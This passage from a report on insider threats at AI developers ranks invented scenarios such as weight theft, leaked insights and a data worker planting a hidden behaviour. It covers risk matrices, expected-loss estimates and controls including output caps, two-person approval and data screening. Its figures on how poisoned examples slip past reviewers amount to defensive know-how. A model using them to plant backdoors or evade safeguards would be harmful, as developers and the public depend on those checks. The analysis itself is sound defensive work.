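A team that uses several methods will find the same scenario repeatedly. It might get "research engineer obtains the weights" from an attack tree, "information disclosure from the checkpoint store" from STRIDE, and "engineer steals a model after missing a promotion" from the critical path. These are one scenario, and counting them as three would overstate the danger.

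The number of possible entries is also a problem. In the invented developer's table of access, 27 of the 42 cells show access. Combining each of those with the four kinds of insider (malicious, recruited or coerced, careless, and an outsider using a stolen account) gives 108 possibilities. The count would be higher if the team listed copying a target and changing it separately.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' requirement for separate security measures works well as a rule for merging entries. If two entries have the same target and similar results, and the same measures would prevent both, the team can combine them and list both motives. For example, a bribed research engineer and a resentful one who copy the same weights belong in one entry. Scenarios 1 and 2 both involve copying weights, but they should stay separate because the administrators can also change permissions on the files,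 and limiting what research engineers can read would not restrict the administrators.

A merged scenario can be too broad. For example, "someone leaks something" covers scenarios 1, 2, 3 and 7, but no single measure would prevent all four. The team should keep a record of what it merged, in case a new control later affects only some of the original entries.

### Adding people who work together

Each of the seven scenarios has one main actor, but some harms require two. Attack trees are the best way to find these harms. Wherever no single employee can meet all the conditions under an AND node, the team should ask which two employees could meet them together.

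At the invented developer, a research engineer can read the weights and a security administrator can disable the safeguards. Scenario 6 already allows for the two working together, since the administrator helps a thief who could be a colleague. A data worker who plants a hidden behaviour might work with a release engineer who ships the model despite a worrying test result. Where the company requires two people to approve a sensitive action, collusion between the approvers is also worth adding to the list.

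There are 4,500 possible pairs of one research engineer and one security administrator (180 × 25). If each person had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing in a given year, the expected number of willing pairs would be 0.0045 a year (4,500 × 0.001 × 0.001), or about one every 220 years. The real rate could be much higher, because a recruiter who has won over an engineer can then look for an administrator, and friends can persuade each other.

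There is little evidence on how often insiders collude. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of attacks on computer systems in the financial sector, in which someone else knew details of the insider's plan in 31% of cases. A co-worker knew in 64% of those cases (about a fifth of all the attacks), and someone else involved in the incident knew in 14% (about 4% of all the attacks). Because co-workers can know about a plan without joining it, the figure for co-workers is better evidence about the chance of a warning than about collusion.

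A helper may also not know what he is helping with, and this may have been true of the intern who scanned Ding's badge. The team should therefore ask whose ordinary favours an insider would need, as well as who might join him deliberately.

### Testing the list against past cases

A list of scenarios is incomplete if it leaves out known incidents. Three of the eight incidents at AI developers described earlier fit the seven scenarios well. Ding's theft and the accusations against Li are close to scenario 3, although both men were engineers and the material was broader than research techniques. The accusations against Alfozan match scenario 7.

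In scenario 5, "an altered model" should include changes to the system prompt. Otherwise, the two changes to Grok don't fit the scenario. The team should also check whether people outside the release group can edit the prompt.

The ByteDance case doesn't fit any of the listed scenarios. The intern allegedly interfered with training, as in scenario 4, but the result was wasted computing. A developer that runs expensive training jobs should add a scenario in which somebody disrupts them. The same entry could cover the dismissed administrator who deletes checkpoints, if the same backups would limit the damage from both.

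The LLaMA and Mistral leaks don't fit either, because they came through outside recipients with permission to hold the weights. The invented developer's table lists only its own staff. If the company gave weights to customers or research partners, it would need an eighth scenario for their employees. The table also omits users' private information as a target, though it was the target in Twitter's case and a company with a popular chatbot holds a great deal of it.

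No public case matches scenarios 1, 4 or 6, but that isn't a good reason to delete them. RAND reports that many national security experts said the public never hears about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know of.

Past cases also can't reveal every omission. None of the eight cases involves an executive who orders staff to bypass a security rule, or an evaluator who uses an unrestricted model to plan a crime. Both are possible under the invented developer's table of access, but neither is among the seven scenarios. After comparing its list with past cases, the team should return to the table and record why it left out each remaining combination of group and target. Without a recorded reason, a later reviewer can't tell whether the team overlooked a combination or judged it unlikely, and can't check that judgment.

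## How are the scenarios scored and ranked?

The most common way to rank scenarios is a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and impact along the other. A green cell usually means that the organisation accepts the risk, a yellow cell that it should watch the risk and reduce it if possible, and a red cell that it must act. A security team could place the invented developer's seven scenarios on such a grid in an afternoon, and executives could read the result at a glance.

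Organisations use matrices to assess risks in areas as different as road building, terrorism and AI security. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, includes an "Access–Risk Matrix" in its work on how outsiders can get secure access to leading AI models. But a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, especially when the worst events are also the rarest, as they probably are with insiders.

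### How a matrix can get the order backwards

The best-known critique is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). His proof uses a matrix with two categories of likelihood and two of impact. Low likelihood with low impact is green, high with high is red, and the two mixed cells are yellow. Cox supposes that worse events are rarer, so that an event's frequency equals a constant, *z*, minus its severity. The true risk is frequency multiplied by severity.

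Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the line between low and high is at 0.5, and *z* is 0.75. An event with a severity of 0.4 then has a frequency of 0.35. Both values are low, so the matrix colors it green, and its risk is 0.14. An event with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05. Its high severity makes it yellow, but its risk is 0.035, a quarter of the green event's.

In this example, every yellow event carries less risk than every green one. Risk is the product of two numbers with a fixed sum, so it is highest when they are equal. The moderate events therefore carry the most risk, but the matrix colours them green. Ranking the events at random would work better than ranking them by colour.

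*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a more concrete example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the one-ounce leak would be rated a medium risk and the ten-pound leak a high risk. Yet the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

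Ranking errors are possible even when likelihood and impact are unrelated, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (perhaps less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineers' journal, found that most of the papers it examined coloured their matrix cells inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

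It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about. The matrix still rated the greater risks higher, although its green category grouped risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found a reversal only after adding invented infections that fitted the pattern in the real data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

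The test covered only twelve infections, all of which fell into the two lowest colours. Vatanpour and colleagues also expect negative correlations between likelihood and severity in many, if not most, uses of risk matrices, because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards. This probably applies to AI developers, since many employees take know-how to new jobs but few would ever try to steal a model.

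### Where could a likelihood come from?

To improve on colour ratings, a team needs numerical scores, and the most detailed published ones come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. RAND scored each of its 38 routes from 1 to 5 for five grades of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The table gives the scores for the five human intelligence routes, and routes with identical scores share a row.

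| Route | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or persuasion; extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted candidates; pressure from an investor or partner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access approved by the company's leaders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and brought experts together in workshops to debate the results. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are a "center of mass" of opinion and not true averages. RAND overruled experts who called a route infeasible for a type of attacker known to have used it.

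This was a sensible use of the experts' time, but it has weaknesses. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so experts who didn't comment on a score could have either agreed with it or lacked interest. People also tend to stay close to a tentative score once they have seen it. The experts agreed less about states than about weaker attackers, so the two right-hand columns are the least certain.

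The score of 4 for bribery does not mean that a bribed engineer has a 60–80% chance of stealing the weights. RAND assumed an average technology company with only basic (SL1) defences, and counted an attack as successful if it helped the thief towards the weights, even if he needed other methods as well to steal them. Each score is also for the most capable attacker in its grade. RAND's definition of likelihood includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead, so a team that multiplied the score by its own estimate of how often people try would count willingness twice.

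RAND used the scores mainly as a threshold. If a route scored more than 1 for some grade of attacker, the matching security level should include defences against it. By that rule alone, measures against bribery start at SL3 and measures against planted candidates at SL4. A developer can use the scores in the same way, to check that it hasn't dismissed a route that experts consider feasible.

### Human routes to know-how

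Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method for algorithmic insights. Before a workshop in May 2025, their experts filled in worksheets on how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker and how well defences could reduce the danger. The researchers combined these yes-or-no judgements and converted them to a five-point scale. They then compared the strength of the attackers with that of the defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strict.

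The experts rated human intelligence threats, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. But in the 2024 study, bribery and extortion scored only 1 for amateurs. The difference makes sense because an amateur can talk to a researcher at a conference but is unlikely to bribe an administrator into copying the weights.

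A high score made from yes-or-no answers shows that many experts thought a route was feasible, not that it usually works. Few of the experts specialised in human intelligence, and the category includes careless talk as well as planned espionage. Still, the result is good reason to give insiders who take know-how a high chance of success. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate how much damage stealing a particular insight would do, so a developer has to make that estimate itself.

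### Expected yearly loss

Once the team has a number for each part of a scenario, it can combine them:

expected yearly loss = people × yearly attempt rate × chance of success × loss

The number of people comes from the table of access groups. The yearly attempt rate is the chance that a given person in the group tries the harmful action in a year, and the chance of success is the chance that an attempt produces the scenario's result. The loss is the damage from one success. Multiplying the number of people by the attempt rate gives the average number of attempts per year. This holds even if employees influence each other, because that makes attempts cluster without changing the average.

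The table below applies the formula to the seven scenarios. The attempt rates, chances of success and losses are all assumptions, chosen to show how the method works. Losses are measured in points, and the theft of the company's best model is set at 1,000.

| Scenario | People | Attempt rate | Chance of success | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers take insights to a rival | 500 | 0.005 | 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 0.04 |
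| Research engineer copies weights | 180 | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 18 | 0.10 |
| Security administrator disables safeguards | 25 | 0.0005 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Data worker plants a hidden behaviour | 150 | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 800 | 7.2 | 0.048 |
| Weight administrator copies weights | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Employee records meetings | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Release engineer ships an altered model | 30 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

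The guesses have some logic to them. A research engineer who copies weights has to get a very large file past the company's network, so his chance of success is only 0.2. A weight administrator moves such files as part of his job, so his chance is 0.6. The data worker's chance is 0.3 because a hidden behaviour has to survive further training and testing. The security administrator's loss of 1,000 would be much too high unless success means that somebody takes the weights after he disables the safeguards.

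The team should also compare the rates its numbers imply with the public record. Here, research engineers would steal the weights about once every 56 years (180 × 0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.018 a year), while researchers would take valuable know-how to a rival twice a year. If five developers of this size had the same rate for four years, there would be 40 such cases. The public record contains two that are roughly similar, Ding's conviction and the accusations against Li. So either the assumed rate is too high or about 95% of cases stay hidden. The second is plausible, because a researcher who uses only what he remembers leaves no files to find, but the team should know which assumption it is relying on.

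How the team divides its scenarios can also change the ranking. Three rows end with stolen weights, and together they total 34 of the 64.7 points, more than half. Merging them into one scenario would put weight theft well ahead of leaked insights, so the team should add up the losses for each target as well as rank the separate scenarios.

A matrix would hide most of this. Suppose the company counts fewer than 0.01 successes a year as a low likelihood and more than 0.1 as high, and a loss below 50 as low and above 500 as high. On a typical three-by-three grid, the research engineers and the security administrators would then be red, and the other five scenarios yellow. The expected losses of the yellow scenarios would range from 1.5 to 20 points, and the scenario with the largest expected loss on the list would be yellow while one with half as much would be red. The security administrators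 are exactly at the 0.01 threshold, so a slightly lower guess would make them yellow.

### Dangerous groups and dangerous positions

Dividing each expected loss by the number of people changes the order. Security administrators come first, at 0.40 points each, followed by weight administrators at 0.30 and research engineers at 0.10. A researcher who might take insights to a rival accounts for 0.04, although that scenario ranks first overall.

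Ranking by loss per person and ranking by group total are useful for different decisions. If a control costs the same for each person, as a background check does, the company should start where the loss per person is highest. A check that made any employee 10% less likely to attempt anything would remove 0.04 points for each security administrator and 0.01 for each research engineer. If a control changes how a whole group works, the group's total matters more.

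The same person can also appear in several rows. A research engineer might copy weights, take insights to a rival or record a meeting, so the full figure for one engineer is about 0.14. Security administrators have the highest figure because of what their accounts can do. The table gives them the same attempt rate as research engineers, and none of these figures measures anyone's character.

### Testing the order

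Leaked insights score 20 points and weight theft by research engineers scores 18, but nobody can estimate any of these factors to within 10%. If the loss from a leaked insight were 5 points instead of 10, that scenario's score would fall to 10 and weight theft by research engineers would rank first. The company might well choose the lower figure if its main rival lacked the chips to use the insight.

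The formula only multiplies, so an error in any factor changes the result by the same proportion. This makes it easy for the team to test how wrong a guess would have to be to change the order. An altered release would need an expected loss more than 13 times as large to reach first place, so its low rank is fairly safe. A hidden behaviour would need an increase to less than three times its current expected loss. If a company feared corruption above all and set that loss at 2,400 points instead of 800, the data workers would rank first, with a score of 21.6.

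If the team has overestimated every attempt rate by a factor of ten, the correct total is about 6.5 points, not 64.7, but the scenarios stay in the same order. The ranking can therefore be useful even when the total is far too unreliable to use in a budget.

The same calculation can estimate the effect of a control. If the company removed read access to the weights from 160 of its 180 research engineers, the score for their scenario would fall from 18 points to 2. This assumes that the 160 have no other way to reach the weights and that the remaining 20 are no more likely than the others to attempt a theft.

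### Ranges and simulation

The team can show how unsure it is by giving a range instead of a single number. Suppose it is 90% confident that its estimate of each attempt rate is within a factor of five of the truth, and its estimate of each loss within a factor of three. To simplify, it keeps the chances of success fixed. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times.

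If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results for research engineers fall between about 2.6 and 126 points. The average is about 36, twice the original 18, because the range extends much further above 18 than below it. Uncertainty about a rare disaster is therefore a reason to take it more seriously, as long as the high values are credible.

The simulation also shows how uncertain the ranking is. The insights scenario ranks above weight theft by research engineers in only about 53% of the runs, which is close to a tie. The hidden behaviour scenario ranks above insights in about 27% of runs, and the altered release scenario does so in about 6%. A team with these figures would have reason to treat the top two scenarios as equally urgent.

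Simulation can't correct a bad range. If the true attempt rate is 50 times the team's guess, a range from one-fifth of the guess to five times the guess will miss it, however many times the program runs. The team also has to decide whether its errors are connected. For example, if it has underestimated how many employees a foreign intelligence service could recruit, several of its attempt rates will be too low at once, and drawing each rate independently would understate the chance of a very bad year.

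### Ranking by the worst credible loss

Two leaked insights a year, at 10 points each, have the same expected loss as one stolen model every 50 years, at 1,000 points, because both average 20 points a year. But a company might easily tolerate the leaks and not survive the theft. If the stolen model helped someone build a weapon, people outside the company would suffer most of the harm, so a developer that counts only its own losses will rank such a theft too low.

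Another method ranks scenarios by their worst credible loss. In the example, the three routes to stolen weights would share first place with 1,000 points each, followed by a hidden behaviour with 800 and an altered release with 100. Insights and recordings would come last. This order hardly depends on attempt rates, which are the hardest numbers to estimate.

Which scenarios stay on the list depends on what counts as credible. If the company ignores anything less likely than once in 1,000 years, all seven stay. If it ignores anything less likely than once in 100 years, the weight administrators drop out, at 0.006 thefts a year, and the research engineers stay, at 0.018. That cutoff would be a poor reason to stop worrying about the administrators, because they have the most direct control over the files.

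The loss figures also need review. Ten points may be a fair average for leaked insights, most of which would be minor, but in the worst credible leak, a rival with plenty of chips gets a complete training recipe. If the team scores that loss at 500 points, leaked insights rank above an altered release. It is probably best to show executives the expected loss and the worst credible loss side by side, and to look most closely at any scenario whose two rankings differ widely.

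### Attackers who change their route

The formula assumes that when a company closes one route, the attempts that would have used it disappear. That is reasonable for a research engineer who acts on his own beliefs, because he can't make himself an administrator, but much less so for a foreign intelligence service, which can look for someone else to recruit. In Schneier's example of the safe, the thief turned to threats when bribes became too expensive.

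Suppose a service has an 8% chance of getting the weights through a research engineer, 6% through a weight administrator and 4% through a security administrator. These invented figures include the difficulty of recruiting each person. If the service picks its best route, closing the research engineer route only reduces its chance from 8% to 6%. Strengthening controls on security administrators first wouldn't reduce it at all, because the service wouldn't have used that route. Against this kind of attacker, the company should keep working on whichever route is currently most likely to succeed.

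An insider may also change his target. An engineer who wants to impress a new employer but can no longer copy the weights might take training code instead. The company would still be better off, but by less than the formula suggests.

To deal with this, the team can split each attempt rate between people acting for themselves and people acting for somebody else. If half of the research engineers' attempts are their own idea, removing read access from 160 of them reliably removes 8 of the 16 points. Whether the other 8 go away depends on whom the recruiter approaches next. The team could also guess how much effort each route would take a recruiter, but RAND warns that such estimates can mislead when the attacker is a state. A state's existing tools and networks serve many operations, so one more attack may cost it far less than the total price suggests.

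The factors also depend on each other because attackers choose their targets. An intelligence service that wants the weights will try to steal them more often when success is likely and the weights are valuable. A team that sets each attempt rate separately, without considering who would want the target, will tend to underestimate the scenarios in which theft is both easy and valuable.

### Which control should come first?

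The amount of risk a control removes per unit of cost is a better guide to spending than the expected loss from a scenario, because the controls available for the scenario with the largest loss may be expensive or weak. The cost should include slower research and the hours staff spend on false alarms, as well as the price of software. The figures in the next table are invented, except for the 16 points in the second row, which come from the calculation above.

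| Control | Expected loss before and after | Risk removed | Cost | Risk removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second approval for security administrators' changes | 10 to 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| No read access for 160 research engineers | 18 to 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Barriers between research projects | 20 to 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Searches of meeting rooms for recorders | 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

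Leaked insights have the largest expected loss, but the barriers that would reduce that loss are tied for last among the controls. The second approval ranks highest, even though its scenario accounts for only 10 points of expected loss. A budget of 5 would cover the top two controls, which together would remove 24 points, more than a third of the company's total.

Following the last column can lead to a worse choice if a control can't be bought in part. With a budget of 4, a company that started at the top would buy the second approval, find that it couldn't afford to change the engineers' access, and spend the rest on the other two controls. That would remove 14 points, while spending the whole budget on the engineers' access would remove 16. With only a few controls, the team can compare every combination it can afford.

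Controls can also overlap. Suppose a network alarm halves the chance that anyone who copies the weights gets them out of the company. On its own, the alarm would remove 12 points in all, 9 from the research engineers' scenario and 3 from the weight administrators'. If the company first took read access away from 160 engineers, the alarm would remove only 4. The team therefore has to recalculate the table each time it chooses a control.

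### Are the numbers only guesses?

A sceptic could reasonably object that the scores are calculated from made-up numbers. Nobody knows what fraction of research engineers would try to steal a model in a given year, and multiplying that unknown number by three others doesn't produce a reliable score. A manager who wants money for a favourite project can adjust a loss figure until the project ranks first. And because "7.2" looks like a measurement, an executive who sees it on a slide may trust it more than the people who calculated it do.

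Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate the damage from stolen insights, which gives this objection some weight. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, argues that teams should stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and instead work out how accidents could happen and check that the critical controls are reliable.

The usual reply is that a company makes these guesses whether or not it writes them down. A developer that spends its entire budget on protecting weights is assuming either that leaked insights do little harm or that nothing can be done about such leaks. Writing that assumption down lets someone besides the security chief correct it, such as a researcher who knows what the insights are worth.

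That reply is convincing for comparisons but weak for forecasts. The example gives the invented company about a 29% chance of losing its weights at least once in ten years (1 − 0.966^10), a figure too unreliable to give an insurer. The example also finds that security administrators carry four times as much risk per person as research engineers. Attempt rates and losses are the same for both groups, so this finding depends only on the assumption that administrators' attempts succeed four times as often, which people who know the systems can discuss sensibly.

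The inputs also differ in quality. The number of people comes from the access table, and the company can check it. The company can estimate the chance of success by asking trusted staff to attempt a theft in an authorised exercise. If three out of ten attempts succeeded, the estimate would be 30%, although the true figure could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. Losses are harder to estimate, but finance and safety staff can at least give a range.

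The attempt rate is the weakest input, and the team can test how much the ranking depends on it by giving every scenario the same rate. At 0.0005, weight theft by research engineers stays at 18 points, a hidden behaviour rises from 7.2 to 18, and leaked insights fall from 20 to 2. Insights therefore came first only because the team assumed that researchers are ten times as likely to take know-how to a rival as research engineers are to steal weights. That assumption is defensible, since changing jobs is legal and common, and few people who do it think of themselves as thieves. But a company that disagreed would have to move insights from the top of its list almost to the bottom.

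## Which limits on access reduce the most risk?

No single limit covers all seven of the invented developer's scenarios. Removing direct read access to the weights, and giving staff tools to use a model without copying it, is probably the best protection against weight theft. Requiring a second approver is the most effective limit on administrators. Separating research projects from each other reduces what one person can take to a rival, but less reliably, because researchers need information to do their jobs. Even with all of these limits, a company could release a model that a data worker had corrupted unless it also recorded and checked what went into the model.

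The most detailed public lists of such limits are in the two RAND studies and a newer draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). This first version of the standard describes what a developer would have to start building now to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from leading AI companies.

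### Fewer permissions, for less time

Least privilege means that each person has only the permissions their current work requires. The easiest step is to delete permissions that nobody uses, such as those of a contractor whose project has ended. This takes little work beyond checking which permissions are unused. It is harder to decide what to do about permissions that people need only occasionally.

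Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend just-in-time access from their third insight level. Engineers have no permanent permission to open a sensitive system, but request it for a task and lose it afterwards. Suppose each of the hypothetical developer's 180 research engineers needs the weights for four hours of a 40-hour week. With just-in-time access, an intruder at a typical moment in the working week could read the weights immediately from only about 18 of the engineers' accounts, rather than from all 180.

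Least privilege reduces the number of people who could steal something, but does little to restrain those who still have access. Unlike an intruder, an insider can wait until his work gives him a good reason to request access. Ding's duties at Google qualified him for the material he took, so a manager would probably have granted his requests. Identity administrators can also grant permissions to themselves.

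The main drawback is the time engineers spend waiting for approval. If every research engineer makes one request a day and each request takes ten minutes, the company loses 30 hours of work a day. Automatic approval would save most of that time, but nobody could then refuse a suspicious request.

### A second person

Multi-party authorisation requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action. RAND asks for it at SL3 for changes to sensitive code, and considers it critical that staff cannot make those changes any other way. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the software that controls access to the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

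Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys. At least one person involved in any operation on weights must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted group of staff. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

Requiring a second employee's approval is particularly useful for limiting what security administrators can do, because a company can't take away all their permissions and still run its systems. It also suits the release pipeline. If xAI had enforced such a rule in 2025, each of the unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt would have needed a second employee's agreement.

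Two people who conspire can defeat the two-person rule, and so can one approver who approves requests without checking them. If a busy approver properly checks only one request in three, about two-thirds of attempted harmful changes will get through, though the risk of being checked may deter some attempts. The US standards body NIST, whose general security rules form the basis of the SL5 draft, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation doesn't help much if an executive can order any approver to approve a request. RAND wants the security team at SL4 to have a veto in practice as well as on paper.

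Delays can also be dangerous. A 24-hour wait is tolerable for a change to the weight storage system, but not when a chatbot has started giving out dangerous instructions. A sensible compromise is to let one person switch a product off or restore the last approved version, and to require two people for anything new.

### Using weights without copying them

All of these limits have to apply to every copy of the weights. RAND bans copies on laptops at SL2, and at SL3 it restricts the weights to a small number of centrally managed locations. It also wants staff at SL3 to use the weights only in ways that make copying difficult, and suggests three:

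- Approved functions. Most staff can send text to the model and receive text back. Researchers who train it further can use functions that run data through the model and send corrections back, without seeing the weights themselves.
- A server with limited output. Researchers can run any code they like next to the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave.
- An isolated room. Engineers can work freely with the weights on computers that have no outside connections, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

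Approved functions need careful review, because one that reveals a little information each time it runs can eventually reveal everything. The isolated room is the most flexible option, but RAND expects it to cost more and to be hard to scale.

For the server, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a limit of perhaps 50 accounts with such quotas. It would let up to 100 people use output-limited servers in general. A researcher using the whole quota would need about 167 years to steal a two-terabyte model. But a thief doesn't need an exact copy, because a version with only four bits per weight can still work fairly well, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the real one.

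On that assumption, the thief needs 200 gigabytes. One researcher would still take nearly 17 years, but 50 working together, or an intruder with all 50 accounts, would take four months. RAND gives 1% of the weights' size per year as an example of a limit on total output. Fifty full quotas would add up to 30% of this model's size per year. To keep 50 researchers within 1%, the company would have to limit each one to about 33 megabytes a month.

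These tools would make it much harder for a research engineer to copy the weights, and most of the 180 engineers could keep doing their work. The few people allowed to make copies would remain a danger, as would anyone who can change the tools' code, so those changes need a second approver. The tools would not stop an evaluator from asking an unrestricted model for help with a weapon, since he doesn't need to copy the model. The main expense would be replacing or rebuilding the popular debugging and interpretability programs that give their users full access.

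### How slowly should data leave?

A cap on outgoing data limits how fast anything can leave the systems that hold the weights. Sending a two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about 185 days.

At SL4, RAND wants hardware to limit the total data leaving across all connections, for example by using low-capacity cables. It gives 5% of the weights' size per year as a possible limit, which is about 25 kilobits per second for this model. The table compares the three speeds. The compressed copy has four bits per weight, assuming the original has 16.

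| What leaves | 1 gigabit per second | 1 megabit per second | 25 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| Document (1 megabyte) | Under a hundredth of a second | 8 seconds | About 5 minutes |

The last row shows why caps protect weights but not algorithmic insights. Even at the slowest speed, an insider can send out a document explaining a training method in minutes. A cap tight enough to prevent this would also stop almost all ordinary work.

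The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups can be right about disruption, because it depends on what the system does. If a token takes up about four bytes, a cap of 25 kilobits per second allows around 800 tokens, or 600 words, every second. That may be plenty for a team of researchers, but it is far too little for a data centre that serves a popular chatbot.

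Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that uses its best model for its own research, which makes a cap more practical. They leave the threshold open and suggest ways to send less data, such as summarising results first or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They acknowledge that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need.

An administrator can lift a software-only cap, so both documents recommend enforcing it in hardware. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the company needs to control devices too. Weight administrators sometimes have to move a whole model for legitimate reasons. Thiergart and colleagues would require them to use encrypted physical media for transfers above the cap, and would keep each isolated weight system within a single building. They admit that the single-building restriction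 might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

### Weights that only the chip can read

A computer normally has to decrypt data before using it, and somebody who controls the machine may be able to read it then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the hardware, which runs only approved code. It mostly restrains people who run the machines but don't need to see the model, including cluster administrators, data-centre technicians and a cloud provider's staff.

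Experts in RAND's 2024 study overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. RAND includes it at SL4, provided that the hardware creates the decryption key and never releases it, the code is audited and signed, and only the model's answers can leave the protected area. That area must also withstand physical attacks, which the confidential computing available for AI chips in 2024 did not.

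Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps in 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and vendors don't claim that their commercial products resist physical attack. Current designs also can't prevent a series of permitted operations from leaking data that no single operation would reveal.

Even perfect hardware would leave the company dependent on the people who write, audit and sign the approved code, so they need second approvers as well. The delay may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Chip makers have to design these features before manufacturing begins, so a developer has to ask for them years in advance. At SL5, RAND envisages sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but can never output its weights. In 2024 it knew of none that existed.

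### Approved software and recorded origins

Caps and confidential computing mainly prevent copying. To prevent unauthorised changes, a developer also needs to control what software runs and know where its models came from.

Thiergart and colleagues require allowlisting and digital signatures in their "Weight Enclaves", the isolated systems that hold the weights. With allowlisting, a machine runs only programs on an approved list. A digital signature lets the machine check that a file is exactly the one that the holder of a secret key approved. All code must also pass tests before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside.

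That would seriously burden researchers, who often work by trial and error. The draft allows experiments with unreviewed code in confined systems outside the enclaves. But an interpretability researcher who needs the weights themselves would have to get every new version of her code tested and signed. RAND recommends allowlisting at SL4 and warns that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review, because they rely on so much other software.

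A valid signature shows who approved a program, but not whether the program is safe. At SL4, RAND also asks for the third level of SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built, but warns that this doesn't rule out tampering with the source code or malicious code from the supplier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add reproducible builds at their fourth level, meaning that the same source code always produces an identical file. A second team can then rebuild the program and compare the results, which would expose an engineer who had changed only the finished file.

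A developer can keep similar records for its models. It can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if a file changes, for every dataset, checkpoint and release. The record for a checkpoint would list the data, training code and earlier checkpoint that went into it, and who changed each one. The record for a release would list the approved checkpoint, system prompt and filters, and the machines that serve customers would load nothing else.

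These signed records would do most to prevent a release engineer from shipping an altered model, because the engineer would also need to sign the replacement. In a case like the one ByteDance described, they could show whose code change came just before the trouble began. They are cheap compared with an isolated network, and they slow researchers down very little if software creates them automatically. Because one person with the whole signing key could approve anything, the company should require several people to combine their parts of the key, a technique that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at their third level.

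Records are much less effective against a data worker who plants a hidden behaviour through the normal process, because his harmful examples will get valid signatures too. A second reviewer may not help much either. Suppose he puts 250 bad examples into a dataset of 10,000, and a reviewer reads a random 5% of it. She will almost certainly see at least one of them, but she'll discover the plot only about 12% of the time if she has a 1% chance of recognising each bad example she reads, and almost always if she has a 50% chance. Knowing what to look for is therefore more useful than reading more data.

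Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all data from outside the company in a separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing whatever the software flags. They concede that the best current methods can't reliably detect harmful content from a sophisticated attacker. They would therefore record which version of the detector checked each dataset, so the company could screen it again when detection improved. The screening would cover examples from outside contractors, but not necessarily those written by the developer's own staff.

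### Compartments for research

A compartment is a set of information that only certain people may see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central defence for algorithmic insights. At their second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. At the third, the company gives each compartment a name, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement, and the permission system keeps everyone else out. The company also bans personal devices and removable drives for AI research and controls screenshots and copying between programs.

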